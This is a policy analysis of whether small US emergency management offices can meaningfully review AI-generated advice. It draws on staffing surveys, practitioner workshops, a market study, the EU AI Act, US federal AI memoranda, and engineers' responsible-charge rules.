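Most local emergency offices in the United States have too few full-time staff for two people to review the same draft. Argonne National Laboratory contacted 7,164 local agencies between August 2024 and March 2025 for its *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), and 1,689 replied. Of these, 57% had at most one full-time employee and 22% had none.

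The true share of offices with at most one full-time employee is probably higher, because small jurisdictions were only about half as likely to reply as larger ones. The share was 73% in places with under 50,000 people, compared with 26% in places of 50,000 to 500,000. Adjusting for response rates gives a national figure of about 63%.

In the survey, 56% of chief emergency officials had other professional duties, for example in a fire department. On average, local offices spent 21% of their time on administration and 15% responding to emergencies.

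The expert who has to check the model may also be the only person available to do everything else. Surveys and interviews are good evidence of constraints like this and of what people want and fear. But they don't compare a model's advice with what happened, so they can't show whether the advice is right or improves decisions.

### What practitioners want help with

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) gives the fullest account of what practitioners want. It draws on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. In the first workshops, officials from 14 jurisdictions most often named public warning as critical to their mission. The task they most often called a drain on resources was situational awareness, or working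 out what is happening and what it implies. One rural manager described constantly filtering "white noise" to find what local partners needed to know.

Participants in later workshops listed 40 uses for AI. They saw the most promise in predicting a disaster's effects and in combining information from many sources. They mentioned planning about half as often. The table shows some of the help they wanted and the part they would leave to people.

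| Work | Help wanted from AI | Part left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Following an incident | Sift data and project its effects | Decisions, and accountability for them |
| Planning | Draft, update and search plans | An experienced planner's check |
| Public warning | Draft, shorten and translate messages | Approval before a message goes out |
| Administration | First drafts and repetitive tasks | Managerial judgement |
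| Helping survivors | Speed up applications for aid | Personal contact |

Participants worried about accuracy and privacy, and about losing the knowledge, experience and empathy their work depends on. Few feared losing their jobs, since most offices are already so small. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* reports similar caution in the Virginia Tech workshops, particularly about bias and systems whose reasoning users can't inspect.

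Planning can be hard to divide between models and people. "The plan is nothing, planning is everything," one participant told Aspen Digital, and others explained that planning is how agencies get to know one another before a disaster. A model could write an excellent evacuation plan in an afternoon, but the school district and the bus company might then never meet, and an expert reviewing the plan would not notice that problem.

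Prediction, the most popular use, is also one of the hardest for an official working alone to check, because checking it requires a forecaster. Administrative help seems a safer place for a small office to start, although participants thought it less valuable than better predictions.

Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 professionals from different parts of the United States and identified 136 specific uses in seven categories. That total is about three times Aspen Digital's, but it depends on how finely the researchers divided the tasks, so it doesn't show that their interviewees wanted three times as much help. Foubert and colleagues present technology as complementing emergency managers' work, and report that commercial products are extremely expensive and usually serve narrow purposes.

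Aspen Digital's participants may be more enthusiastic about AI than most of their colleagues. The workshops are part of an initiative that the Markle Foundation, a charity, launched to advance AI in emergency management, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI are probably interested in it. The participants also included academics and nonprofit executives, so the 40 uses don't reflect only what serving emergency managers want.

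### A comparison with ambulance crews

Emergency medical clinicians also make urgent decisions with poor information, but they have more ways to check it. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them across the United States in June and July 2025 for *From 911 to Hospital*. The clinicians hoped AI might improve triage, coordination and training. They worried about legal liability, privacy, reliability, sensitivity to context, professional autonomy and extra work.

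Nineteen of the 25 described information becoming distorted between the caller and the crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. Another said that some services now use AI to interpret callers, but that it ends up asking a few very basic questions. Hou and colleagues warn that such tools may create false confidence in the information, though one person's remark is weak evidence about the tools themselves.

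A crew that receives a wrong description usually finds out within minutes, because the patient is in front of them. Clinicians who are unsure can ask their partner and then a supervisor. An emergency manager working alone may have no partner. If a model's output wrongly lists a road as clear, the manager may not find out until someone tries to drive on it.

### Will AI save enough time for people to check it?

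In an office with one employee, AI could plausibly take over paperwork and leave the manager more time for judgement. Greenberg and Anderson report that a state official used an internal language model to cut the preparation of a federal disaster request from several days to hours. They also report that another jurisdiction reduced contract costs by more than 90% on a process involving many documents. Neither example shows whether the resulting documents contained more or fewer mistakes.

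The manager may instead approve the output without really reading it. One participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses language models at night to research the plans he works on during the day. He may check the results carefully, but he has no colleague to catch what he misses. Officials also feared that less experienced staff would overlook a model's errors, and several said they were already losing experienced people to retirement and burnout.

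Rough arithmetic suggests that both views could be right at different times. A full-time manager who spends 21% of a 40-hour week on administration spends about 8.4 hours on it. If a model halved that, the manager would have 4.2 more hours each week, enough to check about 25 pages of machine-written advice at an assumed ten minutes a page.

That might be enough for planning, but during a flood the same 25 pages could arrive in one evening. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that reviewers with less time catch fewer errors. The manager can use quiet weeks only to prepare, for instance by checking evacuation routes and writing message templates.

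A manager who is also a fire officer might spend the hours AI saves on the fire department, and a county short of money might cut the manager's post to part-time. Argonne's survey already covers how offices divide their time. Repeating it after some of them adopt AI would show whether those offices spend more time on planning and review.

The value of a model's draft also depends on what the office would have done without it. Small jurisdictions told Aspen Digital that they lack the time to write the plans they need, so their alternative to a hastily checked plan may be no plan. A hastily checked plan could still be worse than none if it sends people to a shelter that closed last year. But an outline that the manager has time to correct would probably be an improvement.

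Outside help may be hard to find. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states may have to take on a larger role in disaster response and recovery, including some work that federal agencies used to do or fund. It lists mutual aid agreements as one factor in a state's capacity. Several small counties could use such an agreement to share a reviewer, at least for plans, though a large storm might leave them all needing that person at the same time.

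### What companies are selling

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) reports a market study by the research organisation RAND, funded by the Markle Foundation. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers searched for products using language models, company databases and conference exhibitor lists. They narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. These products include drones, cameras and forecasting software as well as language models.

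Each of the 45 defined types of emergency work had at least nine products, but more than 40% of the products were not designed specifically for emergency management. Only 12% of the products were for preparedness, while 53% were for response. In Argonne's survey, however, local offices spent 42% of their time on preparedness.

Many of the products would be awkward for a one-person office to run. About 62% need technical work to connect them to existing systems, and only 15% work immediately. One in five works only as an add-on to another product. About 78% need a continuous internet connection, which a storm may well cut. Help may also be slow when something breaks, since 68% of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical support.

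Jensen and colleagues couldn't establish reliable prices even after searching public contracts and council papers, so they report no cost figures. An emergency manager with little time to search is unlikely to do better. The advertised price may also leave out add-ons, the cost of connecting the product and the staff time needed to keep its data up to date.

Buyers also have little independent assurance about how companies manage their AI. For fewer than 1% of products, the researchers found that the company claimed to follow either of two leading standards, the international ISO/IEC 42001 or a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Outsiders can certify compliance only with the international standard. A company may manage its AI well without advertising it. A certificate covers the company's procedures, so a certified company's product could still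 give the wrong evacuation zone.

Aspen Digital's experts named performance most often as a factor they would consider when choosing a product. The RAND study doesn't measure performance. Almost three-quarters of the products are in use at several sites or in several countries, but that shows only that organisations adopted them. Jensen and colleagues still list whether language models can effectively support emergency management as an open research question, and they propose an independent body to evaluate products. This seems a good idea, because thousands of small offices can't each run their own tests.

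Larger offices can more easily afford specialised products and the staff to check them. For now, small offices may well choose general-purpose chatbots, which are cheap and need almost no setup. If they do, the offices with the fewest reviewers would be relying on the tools least adapted to their work.

### Utilities, planners and other countries

Much less is known about the engineers and utility planners who might use these systems. Jensen and colleagues write that utilities, nonprofits and public health agencies appear further along than emergency offices, mainly in administration and communication. They suggest larger budgets, dedicated IT staff and steadier daily operations explain this. But the surveys they cite for the comparison cover governments and nonprofits, so the evidence about utilities is thin. It doesn't show whether an engineer deciding about a substation would trust a model's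 advice, or have time to check it.

The evidence is also almost entirely American. *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025), a study of how emergency managers use social media, notes that AI use varies greatly between countries and calls for research comparing them. Its survey and interviews took place before ChatGPT became available. A country that runs emergencies from a national centre with staff on duty all night would have a very different review problem from a rural American county, so these staffing figures shouldn't be applied elsewhere without checking.

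### Use without permission

According to Bittle, most emergency management agencies don't let employees use generative AI, yet most experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. If they are right, officials are using a good deal of AI-written advice to make decisions without an official process for reviewing it.

The available surveys only partly test this. The table gives Jensen and colleagues' summary of what state and local offices told Argonne about their access to AI.

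| Answer | Local offices | State offices |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI in-house | 11% | 11% |
| Have any access, in-house or elsewhere | 23% | 58% |
| Cannot get access | 37% | 25% |
| Don't know | 22% | 17% |

These answers cover the office's resources and leave out what employees do on their own phones. A manager who uses a free chatbot to shorten a press release might reasonably report that the office has no access to AI. The figures are also at least 20 months old, and use has probably grown since.

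Agencies with access to AI don't necessarily use it, either. In a Deloitte (2025) survey of state agencies, cited by Jensen and colleagues, 79% wanted AI or machine learning but weren't using it. If 58% of those agencies had access, as in the other survey, at least 37% had access but weren't using it (58 + 79 − 100). This is a rough estimate, because the two surveys reached different sets of states and asked different questions.

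A 2026 survey of 1,975 people in police, corrections, emergency call centres, fire and ambulance services comes closer to measuring personal use. According to the press release *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, 23% used AI in their daily work, and half of agencies had no AI policy. The daily users are a substantial minority, and counting people who use AI once a week would raise the total. The lack of policies also suggests that many agencies that "don't permit" AI haven't decided whether to allow it.

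Greenberg and Anderson report that some workshop participants, or their staff, use language models unofficially through personal accounts. Those users said they enter only public information because they don't fully understand how the companies store their data. This protects residents' privacy, but it means they may get evacuation advice from a model that doesn't have the list of people who need help to leave. A complete ban would be hard to enforce, since companies now add AI to ordinary email and office software.

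A direct question would probably underestimate unofficial use, because people may not admit to breaking a rule. Researchers could instead use a list experiment. Half of the respondents would see four ordinary work activities and report how many they had done that week, but not which ones. The other half would see the same four plus "used a chatbot on a personal account for work". If the averages were 1.8 and 2.2, the difference would suggest that about 40% had used a chatbot this way.

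Unofficial use also weakens review in offices that have a second person to check drafts. A supervisor who doesn't know that a model wrote a paragraph has no reason to check it for invented details, and the county that published the inaccurate hurricane graphic could have had this problem. Greenberg and Anderson advise organisations to issue an AI policy, even a temporary one. An approved account that saves every draft would probably do more good than a ban, because supervisors could see which passages a model had written.

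## What laws, official guidance and professional rules require of the human

The law determines who can make an emergency office's biggest decisions, even if the office has no policy on chatbots. Most of these laws are older than language models and don't mention AI. As of December 2026, these older laws do more to keep a person in charge than the newer AI rules do, because the European Union has postponed its main oversight requirements and the White House's rules bind only federal agencies.

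### Who may order an evacuation

In the United States, state law determines which officials can order an evacuation or close a dangerous area, and the rules differ between states. Section 418.108 of the Texas Government Code lets a mayor or a county judge, who is the county's chief elected official, order people out of a threatened area. The Texas governor may only recommend an evacuation. California's Penal Code lets police and sheriff's officers, among others, close an area that a fire or flood has made dangerous.

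A language model can't hold any of these offices, so an evacuation order it issued by itself would have no legal force. But the Texas statute doesn't require the county judge to read the evidence, or even to know that a program chose the zones. A judge who signs a machine-written order after ten seconds has probably complied with the statute. The statute is worth having because it makes somebody answerable for the order, even if nobody has checked it.

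### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets more demanding rules, but only for systems in its "high-risk" categories. One category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Another covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical crews, or sets priorities for dispatching them. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the Act doesn't ban such systems.

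Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

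Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires the system's design to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. This is a weak requirement, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches, so a developer might try to comply by adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual.

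None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for both categories, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

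Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring systems already on the market into line with the Act. For private companies, the Act will apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly, and new copies of the same system are also exempt. A private water company could therefore buy a system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027 and have no oversight duties under Article 26. If replacing a system's language model counts as a significant change, few systems may stay exempt for long, because developers replace these models often.

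The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Does a planner's chatbot count as high-risk?

A chatbot that only advises a planner will usually fall outside the high-risk categories. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. According to the EU regulation's preamble, a system intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience has no safety function. The developer determines the intended purpose, so the same software might be high-risk when presented as a "flood protection system" but not as a "planning assistant".

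The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and systems that only provide information don't count. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. A small water utility without that status could use the same software as a large one and have none of the high-risk duties.

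The Commission's examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how hard the line is to draw:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic, for example when there is a risk of flooding | Yes |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns | Yes |
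| Finds anomalies in electricity-grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under a worker's supervision | No |

The two examples about anomalies describe nearly the same system, since the operator presumably looks at the data in both. So an advisory system can still be classed as high-risk. The last example is odder, because the AI Act Service Desk accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but excludes the system for having no direct link to the harm.

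The outage-warning system is excluded on the grounds that it "only enriches the decision-making options" of people who can choose whether to act on its warnings. It is therefore excluded partly because a human operator is present, and the exclusion removes the rules that would help the operator do the job well.

These examples could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wrote them in May, two months before the EU amended the definition of a safety component.

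A chatbot that discusses plans for a substation's next thirty years fits the category even less well, because the category covers managing and operating infrastructure and doesn't mention planning it. A tool that ranks rescue requests for emergency crews probably counts as dispatch, but one that picks evacuation zones or drafts public warnings probably doesn't, because it neither classifies calls nor sends crews. This seems a serious omission, since a wrong evacuation zone can endanger far more people than a badly ranked call.

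### Rules for American federal agencies

The main federal rules cover advice more clearly. As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21). The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, health, public safety or critical infrastructure, whether or not a person oversees that decision.

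The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it in this way for emergency services, for the safety-critical functions of infrastructure, or for the design of public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. A chatbot that only advises a federal engineer on a dam could therefore be high-impact.

However, an agency can argue that the chatbot's answer was only one of several things the engineer considered, and so wasn't a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum has no numerical test, but an agency could create one by having officials write down a provisional decision before they see the model's advice. If officials then changed their decisions to match the advice in 40 of 100 cases, the agency would struggle to argue that the advice wasn't a principal basis. Counting how often officials agree with the model wouldn't work, because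 they might have reached the same decisions alone.

Vought requires agencies to test a high-impact AI system before using it and to assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train and assess its operators, and provide "suitable" human oversight. These rules do not require a person to approve every answer, and Vought notes that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve it.

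Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But there are two ways around the requirements:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, in writing, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.
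- **Pilots.** A trial of limited size and length is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it, although the agency must still follow the practices where practicable.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. An agency can't learn much about a tool without trying it, and a review that delays a flood warning may do more harm than good. But emergency work makes waivers unusually easy to justify, since almost any check is an impediment when a hurricane is twelve hours away. The published summaries should show whether agencies use that justification often.

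In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued M-26-04, a memorandum on buying language models. Its "truth-seeking" principle says that models should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. That would help a human reviewer, but the requirement applies to the model and gives the reviewer no new powers.

M-25-21 gives the public no rights and covers only federal agencies' own use of AI. It therefore doesn't apply to county offices, which Argonne's survey found often have one full-time employee or none.

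### Control rooms

Utilities run pumps, valves and circuit breakers with operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and other partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also advise utilities to keep people responsible for safety and to have a safe way to keep operating if the AI fails.

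This is the most direct official statement about language models and infrastructure, but it is guidance, so a utility can lawfully ignore it. It also leaves unclear who makes the safety decision when a model only gives advice. If a model recommends opening a floodgate and the operator has thirty seconds to respond, the model may in practice have made the decision, although it is formally the operator's.

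Following the guidance strictly could also slow the response. In the drainage-pump replay by Tian and colleagues, an operator who had to approve each pump start might have been too slow, or might have done just as well. Approval seems more clearly worth the delay at a dam, where opening the gates too early could flood the people downstream.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers work under an older and in some ways stricter rule. State laws generally require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for public works. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines as direct control and personal supervision.

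An engineer in responsible charge has to direct the work while it is going on, which is more than having an expert in the loop usually means. Reading and approving a finished plan usually isn't enough. Engineers call that "plan stamping", and state boards can discipline them for it.

It is unclear what directing the work means when a language model does part of it. An engineer who supervises a graduate can ask why she chose a particular soil strength, and can judge over several years how far to trust her. The engineer can ask a model the same question, but its explanation may not describe how it produced the number, and next month's version may behave differently. It is probably safest for the engineer to set the method and assumptions before the model starts, then check the important calculations by another method.

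In case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and gave them only a high-level review. The client then found faulty dimensions and a missing safety feature. The board concluded that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge. Its opinions are advisory but a reasonable guide to how a state licensing board might see such a case.

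The American Society of Civil Engineers holds in Policy Statement 573, on AI and engineering responsibility, that AI can't be accountable and can't replace an engineer's training, experience and professional judgement. The policy makes the engineer's responsibility clear, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

### An AI-drafted flood wall

If a language model reads sixty years of river records and recommends that a city build a flood wall 4 metres high, the rules on who must check that recommendation depend heavily on who asked for it.

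| Who uses the draft | AI rules | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| A city in the EU | Probably not high-risk, because flood walls aren't on the list and this is planning | Whoever national building and planning law names |
| A US federal agency | High-impact if the draft is a principal basis for the design | Trained staff, with an independent reviewer for the impact assessment |
| A US city or its consultant | M-25-21 doesn't apply | A licensed engineer in responsible charge |

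In the American city, the engineer has to see more than the model's recommendation. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the flood wall on the 17th Street Canal failed before the water reached its top, because the soil beneath it gave way. A reviewer who saw only a proposed height and the river records could not have found a fault like that. The engineer would need the soil samples, the stability calculations and the assumed flood level, as well as a way to change an assumption and rerun the calculations. If the model can't supply these, the engineer has to produce them or refuse to seal the plan.

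The city council has a separate decision to make. If the wall is meant to hold back a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, the chance of at least one larger flood in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The engineer can check the 39% figure, but an engineer's seal doesn't make it acceptable. The council has to decide whether to pay for a higher wall, and it needs that figure to decide. If a model writes "the wall provides 100-year protection", many council members would misunderstand the phrase, even though it is standard.

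If the wall fails, residents could sue the engineer and the firm for negligence. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful engineer would have relied on the draft in the same way, and pointing to the model's output would be a poor defence. The firm might try to recover money from the model's developer, but software contracts often limit such claims. The city may have some immunity, depending on the state.

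The Flood Control Act of 1928 shields the federal government from liability for flood damage. In 2008 a federal judge dismissed claims over the New Orleans canal walls on that ground, while strongly criticising the Army Corps of Engineers. A federal agency can therefore have full authority over a flood wall and owe the victims nothing. A private engineer who sealed the plan has no such immunity, which makes the engineer a likely candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

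European law will soon expose developers to more liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts haven't yet decided when a wrong recommendation counts as a defect, particularly if an engineer was supposed to check it.

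### Do oversight rules make poor systems look safe?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things, such as spotting an algorithm's errors, that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt faulty systems, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of the officials who chose the system.

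Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence and could reject the system.

Green's argument fits much of the evidence about experts and language models. The radiologists who followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in most cases would have counted as qualified overseers under almost any rule. The EU's grid examples suggest a problem beyond the one Green describes. Besides lending a weak system credibility, a human operator can help to take it out of the regulated category.

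One reply is that oversight also provides accountability. If a county judge signs an evacuation order, residents can question the judge at a public meeting and vote for someone else at the next election, even if the judge's review caught no errors. This is a good defence of the laws on evacuation authority but a poor one of an engineer's review, because residents behind a flood wall need the calculation to be right.

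Defenders of the newer rules could also reply that those rules don't rely on oversight alone. M-25-21 requires agencies to test their systems, have the impact assessment independently reviewed and stop uses that don't comply, which resembles what Green wants. But the agency reviews itself, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum also calls for public feedback only "where appropriate", whereas Green wants the public to be able to reject a system before it is used.

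Green's standard might also be too demanding for small governments. A county with one emergency manager can't run an experiment on human review before using a chatbot to shorten its warnings. If the law required such an experiment, the county would probably give up the tool or use it unofficially. A state could run the experiment once for all its counties, though the results might not hold for a manager who works alone at night.

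Oversight rules could also require evidence of how well the human reviewer performs. M-25-21 comes closest, because it requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. It doesn't specify how to assess them, so an agency could use an online quiz, or it could run a drill with planted errors and publish the result alongside the system's test scores.
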